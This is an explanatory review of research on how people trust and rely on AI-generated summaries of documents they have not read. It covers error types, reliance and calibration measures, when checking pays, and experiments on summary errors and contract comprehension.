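# Trust in AI summaries of unread documents, and whether quizzes and cited passages improve it

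## Reliance, calibration and the unread document

An AI summary is a short text that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of writing to produce text) generates from a longer one. People use such summaries to decide whether to sign a contract, accept a privacy policy or act on a report, and many of them never open the original. Researchers in human–computer interaction, a field that studied autopilots and factory controllers long before it studied text, examine how much trust a summary deserves and how much readers give it. To help readers, designers have added citations, shown passages of the original beside the summary, and asked comprehension questions before the reader may agree. Whether these aids work depends on the measure used, and increased trust in the summary is a poor measure, although it is the obvious one.

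In most experiments on AI advice, participants can see what the advice is about, such as a maze or a photograph of a meal whose fat content the program estimates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such experiments, and in 20 of them participants examined the task and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Someone who reads only a summary has no answer of their own, because they haven't read the source document, the full text that the summary claims to represent. Everything they know about the document comes from the summary, whose accuracy is in doubt. General knowledge helps a little, since someone who has signed a few service contracts may wonder about renewal terms, but they can't know from experience what this particular contract requires.

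### One contract, four kinds of error

Suppose a one-year service contract costs $50 a month and renews for another year unless the customer cancels at least 60 days before it ends. It also has an arbitration clause, under which a private arbitrator decides disputes instead of a court. An AI summary gives the notice period as 30 days and omits the arbitration clause. A customer who relies on the summary and cancels 45 days before the end is 15 days late and owes another $600. A customer with a grievance learns about the arbitration clause after hiring a lawyer.

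The wrong notice period is a contradiction, because the summary states one thing and the source document another. The missing arbitration clause is an omission, because the summary leaves out something material in the source document. A slightly worse summary could contain two more kinds of error. Suppose it also promised that the provider will email a reminder before renewal, which the contract doesn't mention. That is an unsupported addition, though it might be true if the provider happens to send reminders. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) separates factuality, which is truth about the world, from faithfulness, which is consistency with the source. A customer who wants to know their rights under a contract needs faithfulness. Finally, suppose the contract lets customers leave early without a fee if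 the service fails for ten days running, and the summary states this right without the condition. That is an overgeneralisation.

Some of these errors are harder to catch than others. A checker can catch a contradiction or an overgeneralisation by comparing the summary with the relevant clause of the contract. An unsupported addition has no such clause, so the checker must look through the whole contract to confirm that the promise isn't there. An omission is harder still to catch, because no sentence in the summary could prompt the checker to look for what is missing.

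Here, an error is material if it would change what the reader does, and a summary is right if it contains no material error.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Trust in automation* (2004), in which Lee and See brought together research on why people misuse machines. Their cases include both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, whereas reliance is behaviour. Beliefs inform the attitude, which shapes an intention, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow, so trust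 guides reliance without determining it. For example, a tenant may distrust a summary of a lease and sign anyway because the office closes in ten minutes.

Lee and See also list what trust can rest on: the machine's performance, the process it uses, and the purpose its designers built it for. When people don't read the document, they lose most of the evidence about performance. A pilot eventually sees where the autopilot has flown the aircraft, but someone who signed a document based on a bad summary may not find out for years, if ever, and so has little track record to learn from.

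Many studies measure only people's attitudes toward an AI system, not whether they act on its answers. Do and colleagues showed 104 employees of a technology company the same answer about Beyoncé's films, which the researchers had written so that about half of it contradicted the accompanying source text. Participants rated the AI system as more trustworthy when the display highlighted or numbered the relevant parts of the source. They didn't have to accept or reject the answer, so the rise in trust could equally be good or bad.

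### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Reliance on a summary, then, means acting on it or agreeing with it. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. As rates:

- overreliance = wrong summaries accepted ÷ all wrong summaries
- underreliance = right summaries rejected ÷ all right summaries
- discrimination = acceptance rate for right summaries − acceptance rate for wrong ones

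Rejecting a summary can mean reading the document, asking someone who knows, or walking away from the deal.

Suppose a reader reads 100 summaries, of which 90 are right. Without an aid, the reader accepts them all. One aid makes the reader warier of every summary, and another helps the reader notice which summaries are wrong.

| Reader | Wrong accepted (of 10) | Right rejected (of 90) | Overreliance | Discrimination | Wrong share of accepted summaries |
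|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 points | 10% |
| Aid that cuts acceptance to 80% for right and wrong alike | 8 | 18 | 80% | 0 points | 10% |
| Aid that yields 95% acceptance for right, 40% for wrong | 4 | 4.5 | 40% | 55 points | 4.5% |

In a study that reported only overreliance, the general-wariness aid would look like a success, because overreliance fell from 100% to 80%. But the summaries this reader accepts are as likely to be wrong as before, and the reader has also rejected 18 good ones. Only the other aid improves discrimination. Published experiments often leave out underreliance. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) likewise calls underreliance understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance.

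*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to distinguish between cases. Warnings and disclaimers can plausibly change how often people follow the AI, but distinguishing between cases requires information about each one. People who haven't read the document don't already have that information, so they need to get it from another source.

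### Calibration, and why it isn't enough

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a reader is 90% sure of each of a hundred summaries, about 90 of them should be right. Over many judgements, one can sort them by stated confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (share of judgements in group *k*) × |average confidence in group *k* − proportion right in group *k*|

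In the example above, a reader who is 90% sure of every summary has a calibration error of zero, and one who is 99% sure is off by nine points, but neither knows which ten summaries are bad. A perfectly calibrated reader can therefore still sign the contract after reading a summary that misstates its notice period. Without access to the source document, good calibration is close to the best anyone can do.

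Lee and See had already distinguished calibration, the correspondence between trust and what the machine can do, from resolution, how finely trust tracks differences in capability. They added specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For summaries, specificity might mean trusting the stated price more than the stated exceptions, if the reader knew that errors were concentrated in the exceptions.

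*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that readers can rely on a model's own confidence scores to decide when to trust it. The usual measure of such scores is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the studies the paper surveys, models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in a model's answers tracks accuracy less well than the model's own confidence does, though explanations worded to fit the model's confidence narrowed the gap in both calibration and discrimination.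 Both papers concern answers to questions. A summary can also omit parts of the document, which a reader can't detect from the model's confidence in the sentences it did include.

### Measures that need a first opinion

Several standard measures of reliance don't work for unread documents. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move a numerical estimate toward the AI's. Half of the newer work that Raees and Papangelis cover measures how often people correct their own mistake after good advice and how often they keep their own correct answer despite bad advice. All of these measures need a first answer, which someone who has never seen the document doesn't have. That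 leaves comparing how often people accept right outputs with how often they accept wrong ones.

That comparison has its own problem. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* that most studies assume an output is wholly right or wholly wrong, and that somebody knows which. A reader of the contract summary may believe the price but doubt the notice period. Researchers can score each claim separately, but that score misses omissions, because a reader can't accept a clause the summary leaves out. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting known errors, plotting how often people rely on the output against how often it is correct, and recording whether people check it. Recording checks matters because, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) observes, outcomes alone can't distinguish someone who relied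 on the output for good reasons from someone who simply went along with it.

### When checking pays

Nobody should check everything. A check is worth making when

chance of a material error × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of checking

In the service contract example, suppose one summary in ten contains a material error, reading the contract reveals such an error 80% of the time, and finding it in time saves the $600 renewal. The expected saving from reading is 0.10 × 0.80 × $600 = $48. If reading takes half an hour and the customer values an hour at $40, it costs $20, so it is worth doing. The break-even error rate is $20 ÷ (0.80 × $600), or about 4%.

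Now suppose a better model gets only two summaries in a hundred wrong. The expected saving from reading a contract drops to $9.60, so a sensible customer stops reading. Overreliance rises to 100%, because the customer now accepts every bad summary. But over a hundred contracts, the customer still accepts only two bad summaries, the same number as when ten were wrong, and saves fifty hours. The overreliance percentage is therefore a poor guide to harm unless it is reported with the error rate.

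Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a formal model of the same decision. Their "verification surplus" is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that a given effort finds the error, times the net gain from correcting it, minus the cost of the effort. The net gain accounts for the work of redoing the task and the chance of doing it wrong. Each increase in effort finds fewer additional errors. In the model, a small difference in checking ability can move people from using AI carefully to handing over the task without any check, even if they are neither biased nor lazy. Who bears the loss also matters, because an employee who approves the contract without reading it saves half an hour, while the employer pays the $600.

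The term people are most likely to overestimate is the chance that a check will reveal an error, especially if it is a spot check. If a summary makes ten claims, one of them wrong, a reader who compares three at random with the document has a 30% chance of finding the error. If it makes thirty claims, one of them wrong, the same three checks have a 10% chance. Suppose one summary in ten has such an error. A clean spot check then lowers the probability of error from 10% to about 7% for the short summary and about 9% for the long one. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) derives the general result that, for a fixed amount of checking, a clean check is weaker evidence of accuracy when the text is longer. These figures cover only errors in the claims a summary makes. Checking those claims won't reveal the missing arbitration clause unless the reader happens to notice it in the document while looking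 for something else.

A customer who follows the rule, skips the check and is harmed by an error has overrelied by the definition above. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this is the wrong way to judge reliance. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, so deferring to the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it errs. They call the usual standard outcome-graded reliance, and prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which people should defer whenever they can expect the AI to do better than they would. For a summary, the comparison should be with what the reader could learn by checking, taking into account the time and effort that checking requires. Nearly any summary does better than a reader who won't open the document at all. Outcome grading is still useful because, averaged over many summaries, it shows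 whether an aid helps people tell good summaries from bad ones.

### Explanations as a cheaper way to check

If people weigh the effort of checking, making checks easier should reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five studies with 731 American crowd workers in all. Participants had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

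The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, where people could manage without it, but it reduced overreliance in the large mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. The same path written out as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did worse than the highlight, presumably because following it is tedious. Raising the reward for a correct answer from one cent to fifty also reduced overreliance. In an exploratory condition with only 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. These results fit the rule well, but the maze was on the screen the whole time, and anyone who looked at a wrong path could see that it was wrong. People reading a summary don't always have the document in front of them, and looking at the summary doesn't always reveal its errors.

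Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They tabulated 29 comparisons from earlier studies, looking for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. All five comparisons with explanations that made verification possible showed this gain. Three of the other 24 also did, but in those the AI's answer and confidence score produced the gain without any explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the table shows a striking pattern but doesn't establish their claim.

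Their examples apply to documents more directly than mazes do. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm it at a glance. If it judges a film review positive and highlights the cheerful sentences, the reader learns little, because the other sentences may change the verdict. The contract summary involves both situations. A reader who sees the 60-day clause next to the claim of 30 days can tell that the claim is wrong, but passages that support what the summary includes can't show that it left nothing out.

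Fok and Weld make a similar point with a harder maze, where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. Seeing a path to the recommended exit hardly helps, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. A customer who asks whether a contract holds any other unpleasant surprises is asking the same sort of question, because the answer depends on the clauses that the summary omitted.

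## Errors in machine summaries and how readers judge them

Whether a summary is worth checking depends on how often summaries are wrong. In the service contract example, reading the contract was worth half an hour if more than about 4% of summaries contained a material error. Researchers have found rates well above that for some kinds of error. But they tested models from 2025 or earlier on science papers, news interviews and product reviews, and they counted many changes that few readers would act on.

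### Overgeneralised science

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a result. It can turn a finding about the people in a study into a claim about a whole category of people, put a past-tense result about one sample into the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation. They counted an overgeneralisation when a summary contained a broad conclusion of any of these kinds and the original didn't.

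Some of these changes could alter a decision. One trial concluded that 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide a week controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for this group. It left out the dose and the 26 weeks, and the trial's conclusion hadn't mentioned safety. Other changes are trivial. One abstract stated that obesity surgery "was associated" with less cancer, and DeepSeek's summary put this in the present tense, which also counted as an overgeneralisation. Overgeneralisations of these three kinds that could affect a decision are therefore no more common than the reported rates, and probably much less common.

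For the ten models combined, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The odds ratio was about 2.6 for GPT-4 Turbo, 9 for ChatGPT-4o and 39 for Llama 3.3, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. Shortening a text doesn't have to broaden its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the full articles with summaries by the medical experts who write *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and these weren't significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might have done worse than the experts.

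They also found that summaries were more likely to contain a broad conclusion when the request told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. The odds were 1.9 times those under a plain request (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). The table shows how often four models overgeneralised when they summarised 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so the highest possible figure is 80%.

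| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

DeepSeek's rate more than doubled, while Claude's fell. Peters and Chin-Yee guess that the effect resembles telling people not to think of a pink elephant. Lowering the "temperature", which makes a model's output less random, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the most predictable setting, than at 0.7. Most chatbot users can't change this setting.

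Peters and Chin-Yee ran their newest models in March 2025, so their results don't show whether 2026 models still broaden conclusions or whether asking them for accuracy still backfires. Their finding that newer models did worse than older ones isn't a good basis for a forecast either, because the pattern was mixed. ChatGPT-4.5 overgeneralised 26% of the medical abstracts, about half the rate of ChatGPT-4o, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet overgeneralised 22%, somewhat more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone who depends on such summaries would do better to test the model they use than to assume that the problem persists or has gone away.

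Overgeneralisation is also only one of the four kinds of error. Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier test of news summaries that found misrepresentations in 15% of ChatGPT's output, 17% of Perplexity's, 27% of Copilot's and 34% of Gemini's. Those figures are just as old, and they don't separate contradictions from unsupported additions.

### Changes of tone and emphasis

A summary can also get the tone of a text wrong. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

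The more recent models did worse. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested only GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama models and Microsoft's small Phi-3, and reported an average of 21.86%. After a peer reviewer asked about other models, Alessa and colleagues added Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. These two models changed the label of about 27% of the product reviews and more than 40% of the interviews. All six models are much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

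It is hard to know how many of these changes are errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings in 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled the other 8% at random, a review and a summary with the same sentiment would get different labels about 15% of the time, as often as the labels changed for the two Llama models on product reviews. Its mistakes probably aren't random, since a review that is hard to label will often have a summary that is hard to label in the same way, so mislabelling should cause fewer changes than this. Still, it accounts for some of the 26%. Even a real change of label may be harmless. In one example, a customer praised a tablet's apps, complained about its storage and said they were returning it. The summary kept all of this in fewer words and would hardly mislead a shopper, but its label went from neutral to negative.

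Alessa and colleagues also came close to measuring omission. They split each original into thirds and computed how similar in meaning the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as front-loaded if it was clearly closer to the first third than to the middle. The first four models front-loaded 4% to 8% of their summaries, and the two newer ones front-loaded 13% to 24%. However, the threshold was a rule of thumb, and the opening of a text is often its most important part. The area chair who oversaw the peer review similarly doubted that every part of an interview matters equally. The measure is also poor at detecting the omission of a single clause. A summary of the service contract could resemble every third of it and still omit arbitration, because one missing clause barely changes the overall similarity.

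Asking for balance didn't reliably help here either. Alessa and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B to cover every part of the text and preserve its sentiment. On product reviews, the summaries became more similar to the originals overall, but the share that were front-loaded rose from 7% to 23%, and the share with a changed label rose from 14.5% to 15.2%. None of the 18 remedies they tried fixed every problem.

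These studies don't give the error rate that a customer with a contract needs, because none counts material errors. They suggest that the rate depends on the model, the kind of text and the wording of the request, so a low rate measured on one kind of document may not hold for another.

### What readers go by

Someone who can't compare a summary with its source can still judge how well it is written. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects trust. The 69 participants had machine learning expertise, and most held or were working towards a doctorate. They saw three versions of research paper abstracts: one written by the paper's authors, one generated by Llama 3.1 8B from the full paper, and one in which the same model had edited the authors' abstract. All the papers predated the release of ChatGPT, so humans very probably wrote the original abstracts. Some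 participants were told which version was which, and the others had to guess.

Participants who guessed who had written each abstract couldn't tell reliably, although they were confident that they could. Participants rated the edited abstracts best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones worst. To rate trust, they agreed or disagreed with statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy" and "Based on the abstract, I trust the research," which someone can do without knowing whether the abstract matches the paper. If editing made an abstract read better, it could have raised trust without making the abstract more accurate. The comprehensiveness ratings have the same weakness. Participants judged whether an abstract communicated the main conclusions, but someone who hasn't read the paper can only judge whether it communicated some conclusions clearly.

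People also gave higher ratings to abstracts they believed a human had written, whether or not that belief was correct. This fits with other findings that an AI label lowers stated trust. But this wariness is general, so it applies to accurate summaries too.

Readers are tempted to treat detail as a sign of accuracy because a vague summary seems more likely to leave something out. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers even when the answers were no more accurate. A summary that gives the notice period as 30 days may therefore seem better researched than one that mentions a notice period without giving its length, even though the 30-day figure is wrong in the service contract example.

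Readers' preferences may cause some of the errors. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may favour confident, widely applicable statements over hedged and precise ones. If so, training would reward a model for dropping qualifications that readers need. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test this explanation.

Familiarity with the subject should be a better guide, because it comes from outside the summary. A person who knows that such contracts usually require 60 days' notice might question a figure of 30. However, reading summaries may not build much of this knowledge. *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared people who learned about a topic from an AI's synthesis with people who learned from ordinary web links. The AI group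 later wrote sparser and less original advice on the topic, even when the core facts in the material were the same. The experiments didn't test whether these people were worse at catching errors, but the results give a reason to doubt that someone who reads many AI summaries of contracts will learn to spot a bad one.

### Summaries that change decisions

The best-known evidence that a wrong summary affects what people do is an experiment by Alessa and colleagues. They took neutral or negative reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios that a model had wrongly summarised as positive, and had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries (UC San Diego, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*). Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals (Live Science, *Reading AI summaries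 makes people more likely to buy something*). Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product.

The paper's abstract and the university both say the summaries made people "32% more likely" to buy. The difference was about 31 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 60%. Live Science also reports that the models hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products, but that figure comes from a separate task in which models judged whether news items were true.

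The gap is large, but it shows the effect of one kind of error, not of AI summaries in general. The researchers chose examples with extreme changes of tone. In the early version of the paper, each of the four models turned only about 4% of product reviews from neutral or negative to positive. If each of those changes raised purchases by 31 points, the average effect over all summaries would be a little over one point. The models more often made positive reviews neutral, which might put buyers off. The chi-squared value that Alessa and colleagues report, 78 with one degree of freedom, also needs some caution. A sample of 70 people could produce it only if they made several choices each, and the standard test treats all those choices as independent. A gap this wide would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

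For readers who never see the original review, the experiment confirms the fairly simple point that people who read that a product is good tend to want it. These readers could not have known that the review was less favourable than the summary, so their choices don't show that they were careless or misjudged the evidence they had.

A summary can also mislead shoppers even when it matches its sources. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. Fake reviews resemble one another, so they supply more of the common themes that the summaries pick out. A shopper who checked such a summary against the reviews would find that they support it.

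Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested something closer to omission, though the missing material was on the same page as the summary. They publicly registered their main hypotheses in advance. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of twelve search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summary was also in the results, but the summary left out one side.

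Compared with a page without a summary, summaries of benefits made readers' attitudes about 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and summaries of harms made them about 0.40 points less favourable. Both effects were small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries of harms had a clear effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

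Summaries of benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who were less familiar with the topic, but summaries of harms had about the same effect however familiar people were. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity after participants had seen the page, though, so the page may have influenced their answers. People who trusted AI more were more open to persuasion on several measures.

The control group saw no summary, so the experiment can't show whether an AI summary persuades people more than a one-sided paragraph written by a person. Perhaps any extra text in favour of raw milk would have shifted opinion. The experiment does show that a one-sided summary can shift opinion even when the opposing view appears nearby. Participants also rated their trust in the summary, and neither its stance nor its position made a significant difference to those ratings. The experiment didn't compare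 one-sided summaries with balanced ones, so it can't show whether readers would have noticed the difference.

### Readers who can't tell right from wrong

To show that people misjudge accuracy, researchers have to vary it and see whether people notice. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs in social services*, using answers to questions instead of summaries. Between May and July 2025 they recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for benefits and had four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. A control group of 31 answered without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer with every question. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance so that the share that was correct varied between caseworkers,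 from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers answered more accurately when the chatbot's suggestions were more accurate, but the gains levelled off. They scored 49% alone, 57% with chatbots that were 53–73% accurate, 73% with chatbots that were 80–93% accurate, and 76% with chatbots that were 96–100% accurate. They would have scored at least 96% if they had copied every answer from the most accurate chatbots.

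The effect of individual suggestions is clearer on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. Compared with no help, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 38% to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by about 18 points. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where accuracy fell by roughly two-thirds even though most caseworkers could have answered correctly by themselves.

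These figures show both underreliance and overreliance. On the 35 questions, caseworkers underrelied on the suggestions by answering differently from a correct one 27% of the time. Overreliance is harder to calculate from accuracy alone, because a caseworker could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong answer. But accuracy fell below the control group's when the suggestions were wrong, which shows that some caseworkers were following them.

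Caseworkers also had little idea how good their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 94 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.24. More than half saw a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, and such a narrow spread makes a relationship harder to find. But other results also suggest that caseworkers had trouble judging quality. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and agreement didn't vary significantly with the quality of the chatbot. Those who had agreed more often so far were more likely to agree again. Years of experience and familiarity with the material were only weakly related to how well caseworkers did.

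Gosciak and colleagues provide better evidence of misjudged accuracy than the purchase experiment, because they knew which suggestions were right and could see what people did with them. Their findings may not apply directly to summaries, since caseworkers saw one suggestion about one rule alongside other possible answers, while a summary makes many claims and offers no alternatives. On the other hand, 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check, and a customer with their own money at stake might take more care. The caseworkers' professional knowledge wasn't enough to tell a good chatbot from a bad one, so a careful customer would need to find the document or someone who knows it.

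Caseworkers who thought the chatbot was more accurate scored higher, even though their beliefs were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy. This happened because even the worst chatbot, at 53%, was about as accurate as a caseworker working alone, so following any of the chatbots more often tended to help. The same trust would have lowered caseworkers' scores if the chatbot had been less accurate than they were.

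## Machine summaries of contracts and other legal texts

A customer who doubts a summary of a contract can usually open the contract itself, often with one click. But few people do, and many of those who read it misunderstand it. A summary could help with both problems. In one experiment, however, an accurate summary written by people made readers more confident even though they learned less about the terms it omitted. A summary written by a language model may also contain errors.

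### Contracts that people skip or misread

*Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2019) cites estimates that between under 1% and about 20% of online customers open terms and conditions or privacy policies. The team ran six online experiments with 7,953 participants for the British government in the summer of 2018. In one, people saw the sign-up page of a fictitious shop. Only about 16% opened its privacy policy, even though they knew they would earn money for correct answers about what they had seen. Even when the link carried a "5 min read" label, only about 33% opened it. The label evidently made a difference because some people expect policies to be longer than they are.

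People may absorb little of a contract they are given to read. *Read but Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers gave people a 28-page bank account agreement and asked them to read it as they normally would. Fewer than 5% remembered that it mentioned arbitration, and fewer than 1% fully understood what the arbitration agreement meant.

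That experiment can't separate people who skipped the clause from people who read it and misunderstood it. To study misunderstanding, Schwarcz and colleagues asked 2,440 Americans who had helped choose a home insurance policy whether a typical policy would cover various losses. A control group of 974 answered from general knowledge. The other 1,466 saw only the relevant excerpt from the country's most common policy form next to each question. The four excerpts totaled 756 words.

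The results in the table are adjusted for differences between the groups. Answers were on a five-point scale, and both "probably" and "definitely" counted as right if they were in the correct direction. "Confident" means very or extremely confident.

| Loss | Correct answer | Right without text | Right with text | Confident without text | Confident with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damages house | Not covered | 39% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
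| Earthquake starts a fire | Covered | 62% | 37% | 46% | 55% |
| Customer of a home business slips on the path | Not covered | 48% | 64% | 36% | 46% |
| Friend slips on the path | Covered | 52% | 66% | 39% | 46% |
| Deck collapses, termites unknown to owner | Not covered | 39% | 20% | 32% | 57% |
| Deck collapses, owner had ignored warnings | Not covered | 59% | 60% | 38% | 60% |
| Faulty switch starts a fire | Covered | 53% | 21% | 40% | 41% |

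The policy text helped with three losses, hurt with three and made no difference to one. Picking points on the scale at random would be right 40% of the time, so the text had led people who scored 20% or 21% to the wrong answer rather than just confusing them.

Schwarcz and colleagues think that many people stop reading, or read less carefully, once they find what looks like an answer. The earthquake excerpt excludes damage from "earth movement", but its last line restores cover for a fire that results from it. A reader who stops at the exclusion will wrongly conclude that the fire damage isn't covered either. In the faulty switch case, the owner had seen sparks and stopped using the switch. The excerpt excludes losses from "neglect", but it defines neglect as failing to protect property during and after a loss, so the exclusion doesn't apply to the owner's earlier carelessness. Schwarcz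 and colleagues call their explanation speculative and note that insurance policies alternate between granting and excluding cover in a way that other contracts may not.

Experts can make the same mistake. Schwarcz and colleagues first thought the policy covered the deck whose owner didn't know about the termites. They changed their minds after several AI models, including OpenAI's o3, identified a later clause that excluded it. People with a degree who said they had read their own policy and understood it very well did no better than others, except on one question.

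The text also raised confidence in six of the seven cases, including two of the three where it lowered accuracy. In the case about termites the owner didn't know about, 57% of people who saw the text were confident, but only about 18% of those were right. In the other six cases, confident readers were right more often than unconfident ones. But confidence rose by similar amounts whether the text had helped or misled readers.

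These results strengthen the case for summaries, because a correct statement that the policy covers a fire after an earthquake would help most readers more than the clause itself. They also complicate the advice to check a summary against the document. A homeowner who compared that statement with the earthquake clause might stop reading at the exclusion and underrely on the summary by rejecting it.

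### What a good summary can crowd out

The Behavioural Insights Team tested the effect of showing people an accurate summary written by a person. In one experiment, participants saw a checkout page for a T-shirt, with the terms behind a link, and answered about 3.4 of 8 questions correctly. When the page also listed four key terms, either as captions to icons or as questions and answers, participants answered about 4.6 correctly. Most of the gain was on questions about the listed terms, and participants did no worse on the others.

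A longer document gave a less favourable result. The team tested three changes to a 1,440-word mobile phone contract: a version cut to about 700 words, the same version with emojis, and the same version with a seven-point summary table at the top. None significantly improved the overall score, which was about 4.5 out of 8 for the original. People given the table scored 7.3% higher on the five questions it answered and 6.9% lower on the three that required reading the terms below it. They were also more confident that they had understood the contract, and they trusted the company more.

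The loss was small, at most a fifth of one question. The team treated these results as secondary and warned that, with so many comparisons, some may be due to chance. Still, a summary could plausibly have this effect. Most people probably wouldn't have opened the full terms on the T-shirt page anyway, so the summary replaced little reading. The phone contract was already on the screen, and some people who would have read it may have stopped at the table.

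If that is right, an omission can do harm in two ways. In the service contract example, the customer doesn't learn about the arbitration clause from the summary, and having a summary makes them less likely to find it in the contract. This can happen even if every sentence in the summary is true.

Confidence was a poor guide to understanding in these experiments too. The correlation between people's confidence in their understanding and their score was 0.02 for a price-comparison site's privacy policy and 0.12 for a social media site's. Understanding and trust in the company sometimes moved in opposite directions. An icon summary of the price-comparison policy raised scores by 6.8% but made people trust the company less. The team suspects that the icons, one of which contained a pound sign, made it clearer that the company earned money from personal data.

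Changes meant to make the full text easier to read did little to raise overall scores. Adding icons throughout the social media policy, which was about 1,900 words long, lowered scores by 7.7%. Using shorter words and sentences in a room-sharing site's terms had no overall effect. It appeared to help people with few or no school qualifications, whose scores rose by 16.9%, but the team looked for that effect only after seeing the main results. Worked examples raised scores by 9.6% on the terms they illustrated but had no significant effect on the total.

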